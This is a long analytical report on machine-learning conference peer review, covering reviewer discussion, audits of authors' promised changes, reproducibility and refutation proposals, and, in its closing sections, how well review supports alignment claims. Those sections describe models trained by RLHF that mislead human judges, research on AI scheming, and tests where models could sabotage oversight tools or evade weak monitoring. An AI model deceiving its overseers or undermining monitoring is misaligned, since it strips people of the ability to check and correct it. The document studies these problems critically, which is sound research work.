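ICLR may have accepted different papers than it would have after a normal discussion, even though the overall pattern was similar. Suppose 1,000 papers have an average score of 5.5 and the conference normally accepts 450 of them. If the new area chairs also accept 450, the pattern looks unchanged, even if 200 of those papers would normally have been rejected. The area chairs had also been asked to reproduce the usual outcome, so some resemblance was expected.

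Public data would allow a more precise test. In 2025, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher first-round average score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 87% of the time, counting ties as half. With final scores, the figure was 94%. Area chairs had no updated scores to use in 2026, so if they normally rely on them, first-round averages should have predicted that year's decisions better than in earlier years. If the figure for first-round averages stayed near 87%, area chairs were probably drawing on the text of the discussion or their own reading of the papers.

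### When one reviewer knows about studies with people

Suppose four ICLR reviewers read the paper on the highlighting tool from earlier sections. Three work on machine learning and each give it a 6. The fourth, who has run many user studies, notices that the paper's study has no comparison group and gives it a 3. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether the fourth reviewer had found a real flaw or misunderstood the paper.

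Such an expert will usually be the only panel member who notices the problem. If one reviewer in five would notice it, as in the earlier example, 49% of three-person panels include at least one who does, and 38% include exactly one. That is nearly four out of five of the panels where anyone notices the problem.

At ICLR 2025 rates, a reviewer in the expert's position had about a 51% chance of raising the score, while each of the other three had about a 1.6% chance of lowering theirs. These rates are averages over every kind of objection, and a serious flaw may persuade colleagues more often than a minor one. But they suggest that an expert is far more likely to join the majority than to persuade it. If the expert changes the 3 to a 6, the paper's average rises from 5.25 to 6, and all four reviewers appear to agree.

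An expert who raises a paper's score after discussion may be right to do so. The authors may have shown that they did have a comparison group, or they may have narrowed the paper's claims. But the expert may also have given in because three colleagues seemed satisfied, leaving the paper with a higher score and the same flaw. The pressure could be stronger if the expert is a graduate student and can see that the others are professors. Hiding reviewers' names from each other would reduce this pressure, but would also make it harder for the others to learn that the expert has special knowledge.

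Area chairs can prevent much of this because they don't have to follow the average score. If only one reviewer has examined the user study and that reviewer objects to it, the area chair can learn very little about the study from the three higher scores. The area chair can ask the other reviewers whether they checked the study's design and disagree with the objection, or didn't consider it. An area chair who doesn't know how to judge a user study can ask for another reviewer who does.

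Conferences could also ask reviewers who change a score to explain in a sentence which objection the authors resolved and how, and publish that sentence with the original score. At present, a reader may find a score of 6 beside a review that lists a missing comparison group as a flaw, and have no way to tell whether the authors fixed the problem or the reviewer stopped arguing.

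## Promised changes and other checks after acceptance

Felix Navarro and colleagues open their interview study with a line from an HCI author's rebuttal: "We will add all prompts to an Appendix." A reviewer who wanted to see the prompts has little reason to object, because adding an appendix takes an afternoon at most. Once the reviewer raises the score and the conference accepts the paper, the authors no longer need the reviewer's approval, and nobody is responsible for checking that they added the appendix.

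A commitment is an explicit promise in a rebuttal to add, change or release something. Reviewers have no good way to treat commitments. Believing every promise would reward whoever promised most, but at conferences that bar revised papers before the decision, such as NeurIPS, ignoring every promise would punish authors for changes they had no chance to make. Chen and Gurevych (2026), in *Commitment Checklist*, write that conferences often discouraged authors from promising new results because nobody could verify them in time. Conferences have since become more open to new results in rebuttals, and authors now make many promises.

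### How many promises authors keep

Chen and Gurevych audited commitments at ICLR 2025 and at EMNLP 2024, a language-processing conference. They used language models for every step:

1. A model read the authors' replies alongside the reviews, copied out each commitment word for word, and matched it to the criticism it answered.
2. A model read the final paper and decided whether the promised change was there, pointing to a section, table or figure as evidence.
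3. A model sorted the unfulfilled commitments by type.

| | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7,192 | 1,050 |
| Commitments | 84,739 | 4,320 |
| Average per paper | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| Most in one paper | 59 | 21 |
| Judged unfulfilled | 24% | 27% |
| Unfulfilled: experiments or comparisons | 28% | 32% |
| Unfulfilled: discussion or limitations | 16% | 18% |
| Unfulfilled: code or data | 5% | 3% |

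The last three rows are shares of the unfulfilled commitments. For an average ICLR paper, the figures imply

$$11.8 \times 0.24 \approx 2.8 \text{ unfulfilled commitments}, \qquad 2.8 \times 0.28 \approx 0.8 \text{ of them experiments}$$

An average EMNLP paper would have about 1.1 unfulfilled commitments, including 0.35 experiments.

Missing experiments are the largest group of unfulfilled commitments, but authors might not break promises about experiments more often than other promises. Chen and Gurevych say that adding experiments is also the most common commitment, but they give a breakdown by type only for the unfulfilled ones. If experiments made up 28% of all ICLR commitments, as they do of the unfulfilled ones, authors would be breaking those promises at the average rate. The categories also don't separate a new user study from a run on another dataset, so the audit can't show how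 often authors promise evidence about people and fail to deliver it.

Under its instructions, the model also counted statements such as "We have added" and "We push this to future work" as commitments, though neither promises a future change. ICLR authors can report changes they have already made in an uploaded revision, which probably explains part of the gap between 11.8 and 4.1. An author who leaves something to future work has declined the reviewer's request, so leaving it out of the final paper breaks no promise.

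### How reliable the audit is

To test the method, Chen and Gurevych sampled 600 commitments and recruited native English speakers online to annotate them. Human evaluators judged 73% of the annotators' answers correct, and three language models judged between 74% and 78% correct. Chen and Gurevych treat the latter figures as the models' accuracy and conclude that it is close to human agreement.

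An accuracy of 76% would be a serious problem for the audit. Suppose the checking model is wrong 24% of the time in both directions, so it reports 24% of kept promises as broken and 24% of broken promises as kept. If authors really broke a share *b* of their promises, the model would report this share as broken:

$$0.24 \times (1-b) + 0.76 \times b = 0.24 + 0.52b$$

If every author kept every promise, *b* would be zero and the model would still report 24% as broken, which is the ICLR result.

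However, the published test doesn't justify using 24% as the model's error rate. It measures how often an evaluator accepted an annotator's answer, and when a model rejected an answer, the annotator may have been wrong. The test also doesn't separate false accusations from missed violations, and it didn't include the preview version of Gemini 3 that Chen and Gurevych name for the final check in their cost estimate. So the calculation shows that the true share depends heavily on error rates nobody has reported, but not that authors kept their promises.

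| Kept promises reported as broken | Broken promises reported as kept | True share broken, ICLR | True share broken, EMNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 24% | 27% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| 24% | 24% | 0% | 6% |
| 0% | 24% | 32% | 36% |

Both kinds of error are likely. ICLR papers in the audit averaged 28 pages, and a model can easily miss a change that the authors paraphrased or moved to an appendix. It can also count one vague sentence as the discussion of limitations that a reviewer asked for. Each verdict is yes or no, so a team that ran two of three promised experiments has to be marked as either keeping its promise or breaking it.

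Chen and Gurevych say they collected the camera-ready versions of the ICLR papers, but many of the papers can't have had one. The audit covers 7,192 papers, and ICLR accepted only 3,704 in 2025 (ICLR, 2026), which leaves at least 3,488, nearly half, without a camera-ready version. These must come from the 4,911 rejected and 2,993 withdrawn papers that Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* counts. For those papers, the model presumably read the last version on OpenReview.

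Authors who promised a change "in the final version" had no such version to change if ICLR rejected the paper. This could greatly raise the ICLR rate of unfulfilled commitments. If every paper had the same number of commitments, and 35% of those for unaccepted papers went unfulfilled, the rate for accepted papers would be only about 14%. The EMNLP rate of 27% avoids this problem because the sample contains only accepted papers, but it depends on the same checking method.

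Researchers could settle much of this by having two experts compare 400 promised changes to accepted ICLR papers with the final versions. That would measure the share of broken promises to within about four percentage points. The experts could also record partial changes and experiments that the authors tried without success. Until someone does this, the audit is good evidence that authors make many promises, but weak evidence of how many they break.

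### Innocent reasons for a missing change

Chen and Gurevych don't accuse authors of bad faith. Authors often have little time between acceptance and the camera-ready deadline, and may have promised too much while trying to satisfy a reviewer. Some run the promised experiment and get a negative or inconclusive result. Others find that the reviewer's suggestion wasn't informative. Authors probably forget many of the small corrections.

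Leaving out a negative result can do more harm than forgetting a promised change. Suppose the team behind the highlighting tool promises a larger study, runs it with 700 people, and finds that the tool doesn't help. If the team drops the study because it "didn't work", readers see only the small, favorable one. The reviewers accepted the paper expecting stronger evidence, but only the team knows about the evidence against its claim. Chen and Gurevych recommend reporting such results in the paper, in an appendix if necessary.

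The audit also doesn't show whether the broken promises affected any decisions. Most rebuttals don't change a reviewer's score, so many promises probably didn't help the authors. The important promises are the ones that persuaded a reviewer or an area chair, and someone would have to read the discussion to find them.

### What each remedy would catch

Researchers have proposed several checks for the period after the rebuttal, and each catches different problems. The examples in the table are faults that a published paper on the highlighting tool could have.

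| Fault in the published paper | Check most likely to catch it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The authors forgot to add the false-alarm count they promised | Commitment checklist | About three cents per paper, plus the authors' time |
| The authors never made a change that decided the paper's acceptance | Conditional acceptance | A supervising reviewer's time |
| A mistake in a script inflated the share of errors caught | Required evaluation code | Five minutes to an hour per paper |
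| Someone changed a number after the analysis | Tamper-evident results | An independent signing service |
| The published code doesn't produce the published result | Code verification | Volunteers' time and computing |
| The improvement was a lucky result | Replication with new participants | Recruiting and paying people |
| The study had no comparison group, so its conclusion doesn't follow | Published refutation | Reviewing a second paper |

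Chen and Gurevych propose a commitment checklist. Before the decision, software would list the promises in a rebuttal and show them to the authors. Before the camera-ready deadline, the authors would run the software on their final draft. For each promise it couldn't match to a change, they would point to the relevant section, explain why they didn't make the change, or report a mistake by the software. A conference could repeat the check on the version they submit and give its program chairs a count of serious omissions.

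Chen and Gurevych estimate the cost at $0.0278 per EMNLP paper. At that price, checking the roughly 5,400 papers ICLR accepted in 2026 would cost about $150, though longer papers with more promises would cost somewhat more. The model's errors matter less here than in the audit because the authors can correct them. The checklist would mostly catch things people forget, such as releasing code or explaining a term.

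The checklist would be less effective against authors who never meant to keep a promise, because they can write "lack of time" and publish anyway. Authors might also respond by promising less or making vague promises ("we will consider expanding the discussion"). Chen and Gurevych raise this possibility and suggest that a conference test the checklist on some of its papers first. Publishing the completed checklist beside the reviews would make it more useful, because readers could see if a promised experiment had failed.

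Some venues have tried conditional acceptance, in which they accept a paper only if its authors make certain changes. A supervising reviewer, often called a shepherd, checks the new version before publication. Unlike the other remedies, conditional acceptance can keep a paper out of the proceedings if its authors don't make the promised changes.

Checking conditions would be manageable if area chairs set them only where the decision depends on them. If ICLR had made a tenth of its 2026 acceptances conditional and each check took two hours, the checks would have taken about 1,070 hours. That year's reviews took roughly 228,000 hours, assuming three hours each. But shepherds would have to be available after the decision, and a shepherd who knows little about user studies might approve a poor one.

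Conferences also have a fixed date, whereas a journal can wait. If acceptance depends on a new study with doctors, the authors may not finish in time, and the chairs then have to drop either the paper or the condition. The condition should be that the authors run the study and report it, whatever the result. Requiring a good result would give them a strong reason to keep analyzing the data until they found an improvement.

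### Checking the reported numbers

Authors can make every change they promised and still report wrong numbers. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, want authors to submit records of their main experiments with the paper, including logs of the training and test runs, the model's outputs, and the code that computes the reported scores from those outputs. A reviewer would run this code and compare the results with those in the paper. The conference would then publish a rating of how closely the two matched.

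In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a short script took about five minutes, and checking a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. Such a check would catch copying errors and mistakes in calculating a score, but not forged output files or a model trained on the test questions. Authors could claim an exemption for private data if they justified it, but Hicsonmez and colleagues say reviewers may value such experiments less.

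The researchers also propose that a reviewer confirm, by the time the conference opens, that the online repository for any promised code holds the expected software. Reviewers sometimes give authors credit for promising to release code, yet the researchers easily found repositories that had contained only the words "code coming soon" for a year or more. At five large machine learning and computer vision conferences, the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 and is now about 40% to 50%, depending on the conference.

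Logs and output files come from the authors, who can edit them. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose a record that authors can't change without detection. Their tool, K-Veritas, works in four steps:

1. The authors start their program through K-Veritas, which watches it run.
2. K-Veritas records the code, the printed results and the computer's activity, then computes a digest, a short string that changes if anything in the record changes.
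3. An independent service signs the digest with a key the authors don't have.
4. Anyone can later check the signature. If the authors have altered a result in the record, the check fails.

The service receives only the digest, not the data. The signed record also lists failed and interrupted runs, which makes it harder to try ten times and report only the best attempt. But authors can still do the other nine runs outside the tool. They can also write a program that does a lot of computing and then prints whatever numbers they want, or tamper with the operating system. Keita and Homan reply that faking a result would at least require more than a text editor.

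Their proposal needs an independent organization that researchers trust to sign results, and they estimate that conferences couldn't require it for three to eight years. They built the tool, so they have an interest in its adoption. They concede that it can't tell a well-designed experiment from a bad one.

Voluntary checks have a poor record, which is the best argument for requirements like these. Keita and Homan cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine learning papers from leading security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and 44% of those materials ran successfully. Some of these conferences had introduced committees to evaluate the materials, but this made no statistically significant difference to whether authors supplied materials or whether the materials worked.

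### Letting other researchers check

Other researchers can spend more time checking a published paper than its reviewers could. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) proposes letting anyone submit a report on an attempt to check published results. A successful report would earn the original paper a badge, with a link to the report. One badge would be for reproducing the results with the authors' code, and another for reproducing them with newly written code. Reviewers would also assess reports of failure, and the original authors could respond.

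Each paper could earn each badge only once, to encourage people to check papers that aren't famous. Students could do much of the work and would get a publication they can cite. Editors would have more to review, and some people would fake reports to collect credit. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest a pilot with five to ten papers over six months.

Reproducing a paper's results with newly written code is harder than rerunning the original code. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Raff, who tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without consulting the authors' code and could reproduce 63.5% of the papers. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped, so many failures may come from incomplete descriptions rather than false results.

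Coding agents have made this kind of checking much less work. In July and August 2026, the AI company Hugging Face ran a 19-day event in which people directed agents to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants made 6,816 attempts at 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. It rated 266 papers as fully reproduced. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

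These figures aren't a failure rate for ICML, because some papers came without the necessary materials and some agents tested a claim at a smaller scale than the original. The conflicting results also show that a single failed attempt is weak evidence about a paper. But the event covered more papers than volunteers could plausibly have checked by hand in 19 days. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 participants to ask could get $20 each in computing credit, for a total of at most $15,000, not counting what participants paid to use their agents.

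In *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS also announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which began as a community experiment at ICLR 2018, would become a track of the 2026 conference. NeurIPS acknowledged that the field's usual standard of novelty doesn't reward people who test old results, and it welcomed careful reports of failure as well as confirmations.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that the journal TMLR accept a paper before a committee checks that it suits the track. Authors present their work at NeurIPS, but it doesn't appear in the proceedings. The track strongly recommends sharing code but doesn't require it. The papers that authors examine must have appeared in a leading machine learning conference or journal since 2025. A team that repeated the highlighting study could use this route if the original was an ICML paper, but probably not if it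 was a CHI paper.

MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, to be presented in Sydney on December 10. Four of them together examine only two original papers. The titles mostly concern vision, fairness and the inner workings of models, and none mentions a new study with people. A track this small can show that the field values reproducibility work, but it can check only a tiny share of the thousands of papers NeurIPS accepts each year.

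### When the results are real but the conclusion is wrong

None of these checks helps much if the code runs and the numbers match but the paper draws the wrong conclusion from them. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the debate over "model collapse" as an example. Several prominent papers predicted that AI models would quickly get worse as they were trained on text and images made by earlier models. The experiments did show this, but the researchers trained each new model only on the previous model's output. When other teams mixed in real data, which is closer to what developers do, the models got little or no worse.

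A researcher who finds such a problem has few places to report it. Large machine learning conferences have no editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction. Few people see public comments on OpenReview, and readers may judge a social media thread by its author's popularity. Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to review critiques like other papers and link them to the work they criticize.

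One objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. Another is that conferences already accept important critiques in their main tracks, although Schaeffer and colleagues say reviewers are often indifferent to them. Because a critique can also be wrong, Schaeffer and colleagues want the criticized paper's authors to take part in the review. They describe researchers who declared a defense against attacks on image classifiers ineffective, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim.

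As a sample submission, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote a critique of a paper that ICLR 2025 had selected for a talk. Using the paper's own evidence and new experiments with its code, they concluded that the evidence didn't support its central claim. The NeurIPS reproducibility track has since accepted and given an award to a critique by Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch of min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word. The existing track therefore already has room for some refutations, and a separate track for refutations would mainly help with critiques that don't try to reproduce anything.

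### Which checks suit studies with people

Most of these proposals rely on researchers being able to share their data and rerun the experiment on a computer. In studies with people, often neither is possible. Participants may not have agreed to let strangers see their answers, and rerunning the analysis doesn't show how other people would behave.

The commitment checklist avoids both problems because it needs only the rebuttal and the final paper. It would suit promises to report how researchers recruited participants, how many they excluded, or how often people raised false alarms. Authors already have this information, so they have little excuse for leaving it out.

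Conditional acceptance suits promises that matter more, and a shepherd can sometimes look at data that the authors can't publish. But if the consent form said that only the research team would see participants' answers, the authors can't show those answers to a shepherd. They can avoid this problem in advance by adding a sentence to the form that allows confidential checks.

Evaluation code would work well for many simple studies. For the highlighting tool, a reviewer needs a table with one row per judgment, giving a random participant number, whether the person had the tool, whether the chatbot's answer was wrong, and whether the person accepted it. The table doesn't need names, ages or written comments. A script can use it to recalculate the errors caught and the false alarms, and to account for each person making several judgments.

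Removing names doesn't always make data anonymous. Colleagues could probably recognize one of 12 radiologists from a single hospital by age and years of experience, and chat transcripts often contain private details. In such cases the authors could publish the totals for each group and submit the script with made-up rows, so that a reviewer can at least check the method. Reviewers should not penalize the authors for withholding the real rows if the privacy reason is sound, because that would discourage research on patients and other people whose data need protection.

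Tamper-evident records protect privacy well but prove less about a study with people than about a model. K-Veritas could show that a given analysis of a given file produced the reported result, but not that real people filled in the answers. For online studies, the recruitment company could provide better evidence by confirming how many people took part and when.

Code verification by outside researchers has a similar limit. It would confirm the calculations in a study of 12 lab colleagues, but the sample would still be unrepresentative. It may also miss studies with restricted data. López-Moreno and colleagues worry about people harassing authors for access, and advise verifiers to pick a different paper if the materials aren't available. That is fair to the authors, but it leaves papers that outsiders can't easily examine unchecked.

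Critics don't need private data to refute a study if the flaw is in its design. Anyone can point out that a study had no comparison group, for example, if the paper describes the design. Many papers don't report enough detail for this, as the audit of human evaluations by Mei and colleagues showed. Schaeffer and colleagues would also judge critiques partly by how influential the original paper was, so a weak study of an obscure tool would probably go unchallenged.

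Only a replication with new participants can show whether a result about people holds up, but it is also the most expensive check. If each session takes 20 minutes at $15 an hour, paying the 706 people in the earlier sample-size example would cost about $3,530, before recruitment fees and the researchers' time. Conferences can't do this for every paper. It makes most sense for results that people are about to rely on, such as evidence that a warning label works when a company plans to add that label to a widely used product.

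Authors can make a later replication much easier by saving exactly what participants saw. For the highlighting tool, they would save the chatbot's answers, the highlighted sentences and the instructions, along with the list of planted errors. None of this is private, and another team could show the same material to new participants years later. If the authors record only the chatbot's name and the company withdraws that model, nobody can repeat the study exactly.

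## What this implies for published safety and alignment methods

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and much of it relies on people noticing when a system gets something wrong. Many alignment methods come with a claim that people can judge, correct or rightly trust a model. Such claims need evidence from people, but conference review seldom ensures that papers provide it, so acceptance is weak support for the claims.

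| Step | Support | Data or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Many alignment methods make claims about people | Individual papers, but no count of how many | Mostly inference |
| Those claims need evidence from people | What the claims mean, and experiments in which simulated users behaved unlike real ones | Both |
| Review seldom secures the evidence | Conference rules, and audits of papers in neighboring fields | Data, but not about alignment papers |
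| Acceptance is weak support for the claims | The other three steps | Inference |

The argument doesn't apply to all safety research. If researchers develop a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, they can test it on the model alone. They need participants only if they also claim, for example, that an auditor who uses their method will find problems sooner.

### Alignment methods that depend on people

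Debate depends on people. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope the judge will find it easier to spot a bad argument than to work out the answer alone. They call methods like this scalable oversight because these methods are meant to keep working when AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, which NeurIPS accepted in 2024, compares debate with two alternatives. In one, a single AI system tries to convince the judge, which can ask it questions. In the other, the judge answers without help. The stated aim is to let people supervise superhuman AI, but all the judges were language models, weaker than the systems they judged. Using models as judges made it practical to test many kinds of gap between judge and debater, in mathematics,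 coding, logic and questions about images. The results are direct evidence about weak models judging strong ones, and they apply to people only if people and weak models are misled by similar arguments.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with AI judges. Human judges assessed claims correctly 70.1% of the time, ordinary AI judges 69.8%, and AI judges with human-like personas 78.5%.

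The first two figures are encouraging for using a model as a stand-in for people, but judges with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes. If a person and a model each judge 70 out of 100 claims correctly, they may both be right on only 40. Giving the models personas also moved their accuracy further from the human figure. Rahman and colleagues suggest that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. That would be a reason to use AI judges instead of people, but it wouldn't tell us how well people judge.

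### How much acceptance should change a reader's mind

Reviewers could insist on evidence from people, but the conferences' rules don't require it, and the audits described earlier found that papers often omit tests with people or report them poorly. Nobody appears to have audited alignment papers in this way. Alignment researchers may be more careful than average because they worry about oversight failing, or less careful because most trained in machine learning rather than in studying people.

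How much acceptance reveals depends on how much more often reviewers accept methods that work than methods that don't. Imagine that half of all submitted oversight methods really help people catch errors. If reviewers accept 35% of the useful methods and 25% of the useless ones, the chance that an accepted method is useful is

$$\frac{0.35}{0.35+0.25} \approx 0.58$$

A reader who started at 50% should move to 58%. If reviewers accepted only 5% of the useless methods, the reader should move to 88%.

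A good study with participants can do more than either. If a randomized study has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist, a positive result raises the chance that the method works to

$$\frac{0.80}{0.80+0.05} \approx 0.94$$

The acceptance rates are invented, and the last figure assumes the authors would have published a negative result too. Still, a reader of an oversight paper will usually learn more from the section on participants than from the name of the conference.

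### A paper that did test people

Even a serious study with participants can leave its main claim in doubt. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models into assistants, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025). In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The researchers suspected this could teach a model to convince people it was right when it was wrong.

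The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the reading task, QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, APPS, it wrote computer programs. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the right answers. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which participants accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

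Wen and colleagues also tested probing, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Probing is among the best methods for detecting deception that researchers have planted, but it didn't generalize to the misleading answers in this study.

ICLR published the paper in 2025. The paper's participant study meets many of the standards described in earlier sections. The researchers knew which outputs were wrong, but the participants didn't, and the researchers counted how often participants accepted wrong outputs from models with and without RLHF. The study was also large, at 150 hours, which is enough time for 900 to 3,000 judgments at three to ten minutes each.

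The later criticism was about how the researchers trained the models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on the paper. They reran the reading experiment, without the participants, and got the same pattern as the original: the reward model's scores went up while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that their trained models gave almost the same answer every time, either always A or always B, in about 98% of cases. They then read the code and found two likely reasons:

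- The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each story, although it could have read about 4,000. When the critics asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that between 86% and 89% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question.
- The reward model never saw the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but had no way to check whether the answer was correct.

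A model in this position can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to sound convincing. In the programming task, the training code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories. They also switched to a newer language model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

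Their result also has gaps. They changed several things at once. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped sharply but the original pattern didn't return, so the new model or the new instructions may explain part of the difference. They retested only one of the paper's setups and didn't repeat the study with people. They accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead, but they dispute the evidence that ordinary training did so here.

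Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate. They wanted a poorly informed reward model because real evaluators have little time and can't check a long article for every answer. They never told the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They added that training software commonly shortens text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have to do it. They stand by their claim but concede that people can disagree about where unintended deception begins.

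The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these models probably holds, whatever the cause. The claim that a standard training process caused this is weaker, and it is the claim that made the paper important to developers. A reward model without access to the story may be a fair imitation of a hurried evaluator, but readers can't judge that unless they know about the limitation. According to Chandna and colleagues, the paper didn't mention these parts of the setup.

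An expert in user studies could therefore have approved the experiment with participants and missed the problem. A reviewer who checked only that the code reproduced the published result could have missed it too, because the critics' rerun matched that result. The most useful question would have been how much of each story the two models saw. The authors could have answered in two sentences, and reviewers could then have asked for a narrower claim.

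### What audits of safety evidence have found

Tests of AI models can also fail to measure what their names suggest. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. It examines the benchmarks' construct validity, meaning whether they measure what they are supposed to. Only about 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

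Poor construct validity can easily mislead safety researchers. For example, researchers might test honesty by asking a model factual questions and counting each wrong answer as a lie. A model that knew few facts would look dishonest, and would seem to become more honest as it learned more. Adding more questions would not fix this.

The audit covers only articles that reviewers accepted, so it can't show whether rejected benchmarks were worse, and reviewers may have filtered out many poor ones. It also covers benchmarks in general, only some of which test safety. *Measuring what Matters* offers a checklist that could help people who want to build better benchmarks. But the human-evaluation audits showed that authors often leave out details even when they are on a checklist.

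In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system is scheming when it secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Some of the ape projects reported impressive conversations in sign language. But Herbert Terrace, who ran one of them, later studied recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and concluded that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

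Summerfield and colleagues see three of the same weaknesses in scheming research: researchers are too quick to attribute human traits to models, rely too much on anecdotes and description, and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. For example, when a paper presents a striking transcript in which a model appears to plan a lie, readers also need to know how many transcripts the researchers collected, what instructions the model had, and how often it behaved the same way when it had nothing to gain.

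Anecdotes deserve more weight in safety research than in most fields, because one real case of sabotage shows that a model is capable of it. But they can't show how often sabotage happens or why. *Lessons from a Chimp* also criticizes how a field works without counting how many of its papers have each fault, so it can't show how common the faults are. Researchers have been able to test published defenses against attacks on AI models more directly, and have often broken them with attacks designed to defeat them.

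### How well experts judge safety research

Better reviewers might catch more of these problems, but even experienced safety researchers often disagree about which work is promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a test made of 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. The test measures how often a model prefers the same proposal as the researchers.

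Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for a typical pair of proposals is probably lower, because the test includes only judgments that researchers felt strongly about. If researchers felt strongly about half of all pairs, and agreed 77% of the time on those and 55% on the rest, overall agreement would be 66%. Discussion may also have raised agreement within the group without making other experts more likely to agree, as happened with the NeurIPS committees.

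These preferences also don't show which proposals would work. To find out, researchers would have to run both experiments in each pair and agree on which one the field learned more from. Judging a finished paper is also a different task, because the reviewer can see the results but has to decide whether to believe them. The test is most relevant to reviewers' opinions about significance, which are a large part of any conference score.

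Language models can't yet make up for the shortage of expert reviewers. The best model in the original test, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even this result is hard to distinguish from luck. Models may still be useful for narrower jobs, such as detecting that training code cuts off a story.

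### Review outside conferences

Much of the evidence about the safety of the most capable models never goes to a conference. Developers publish it in their own reports and sometimes ask outsiders to review them. For example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with a review by two of its own researchers and another by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

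Conference reviewers normally see little beyond the submission. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the passages it planned to withhold, along with other material, so METR could check whether the public version represented the evidence fairly.

METR also checks revisions, which conferences seldom do after acceptance. In early 2026 it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the first dated February 11 and the second received on March 3. METR (2026) published both reviews, with an appendix explaining how they differed, and said it would publish another if changes in the public version affected its opinions. It found the evidence in the revised report generally clear, although more analysis would have improved some parts. Both reviews were public by March 12, about four weeks after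 the date of the first version, whereas NeurIPS takes about 20 weeks to reach a decision.

Access to private evidence mattered more in October 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

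A conference reviewer who saw only the public evidence would probably have rated the monitoring more highly than someone who had also seen the unpublished examples. More reviewers, or more careful ones, would not have helped, because they would not have seen the examples either.

Reviews like METR's have serious weaknesses too. The company can decide who reviews its report and what they see, and it can go ahead whatever they conclude. The report usually gets one outside review, while a conference paper gets three or four. Readers also have to trust the reviewer's description of the withheld evidence.

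Government evaluators can run their own tests instead of relying on a company's results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of three Anthropic models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that the company hadn't yet released. A conference reviewer can't test a model before release unless its developer grants access. In AISI's simulated scenarios, the models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to weaken safety measures or put subtle bugs into oversight tools. A model may behave differently when the work is real.

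STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, helps readers without special access see what a developer has left out of a report. For example, they can use it to check a report claiming that a model gives novices little help with dangerous laboratory work. Conference reviewers could do the same, but many of these reports never reach them. A developer can meet a reporting standard by fully describing a poor test, so someone still has to judge whether the test was good enough.

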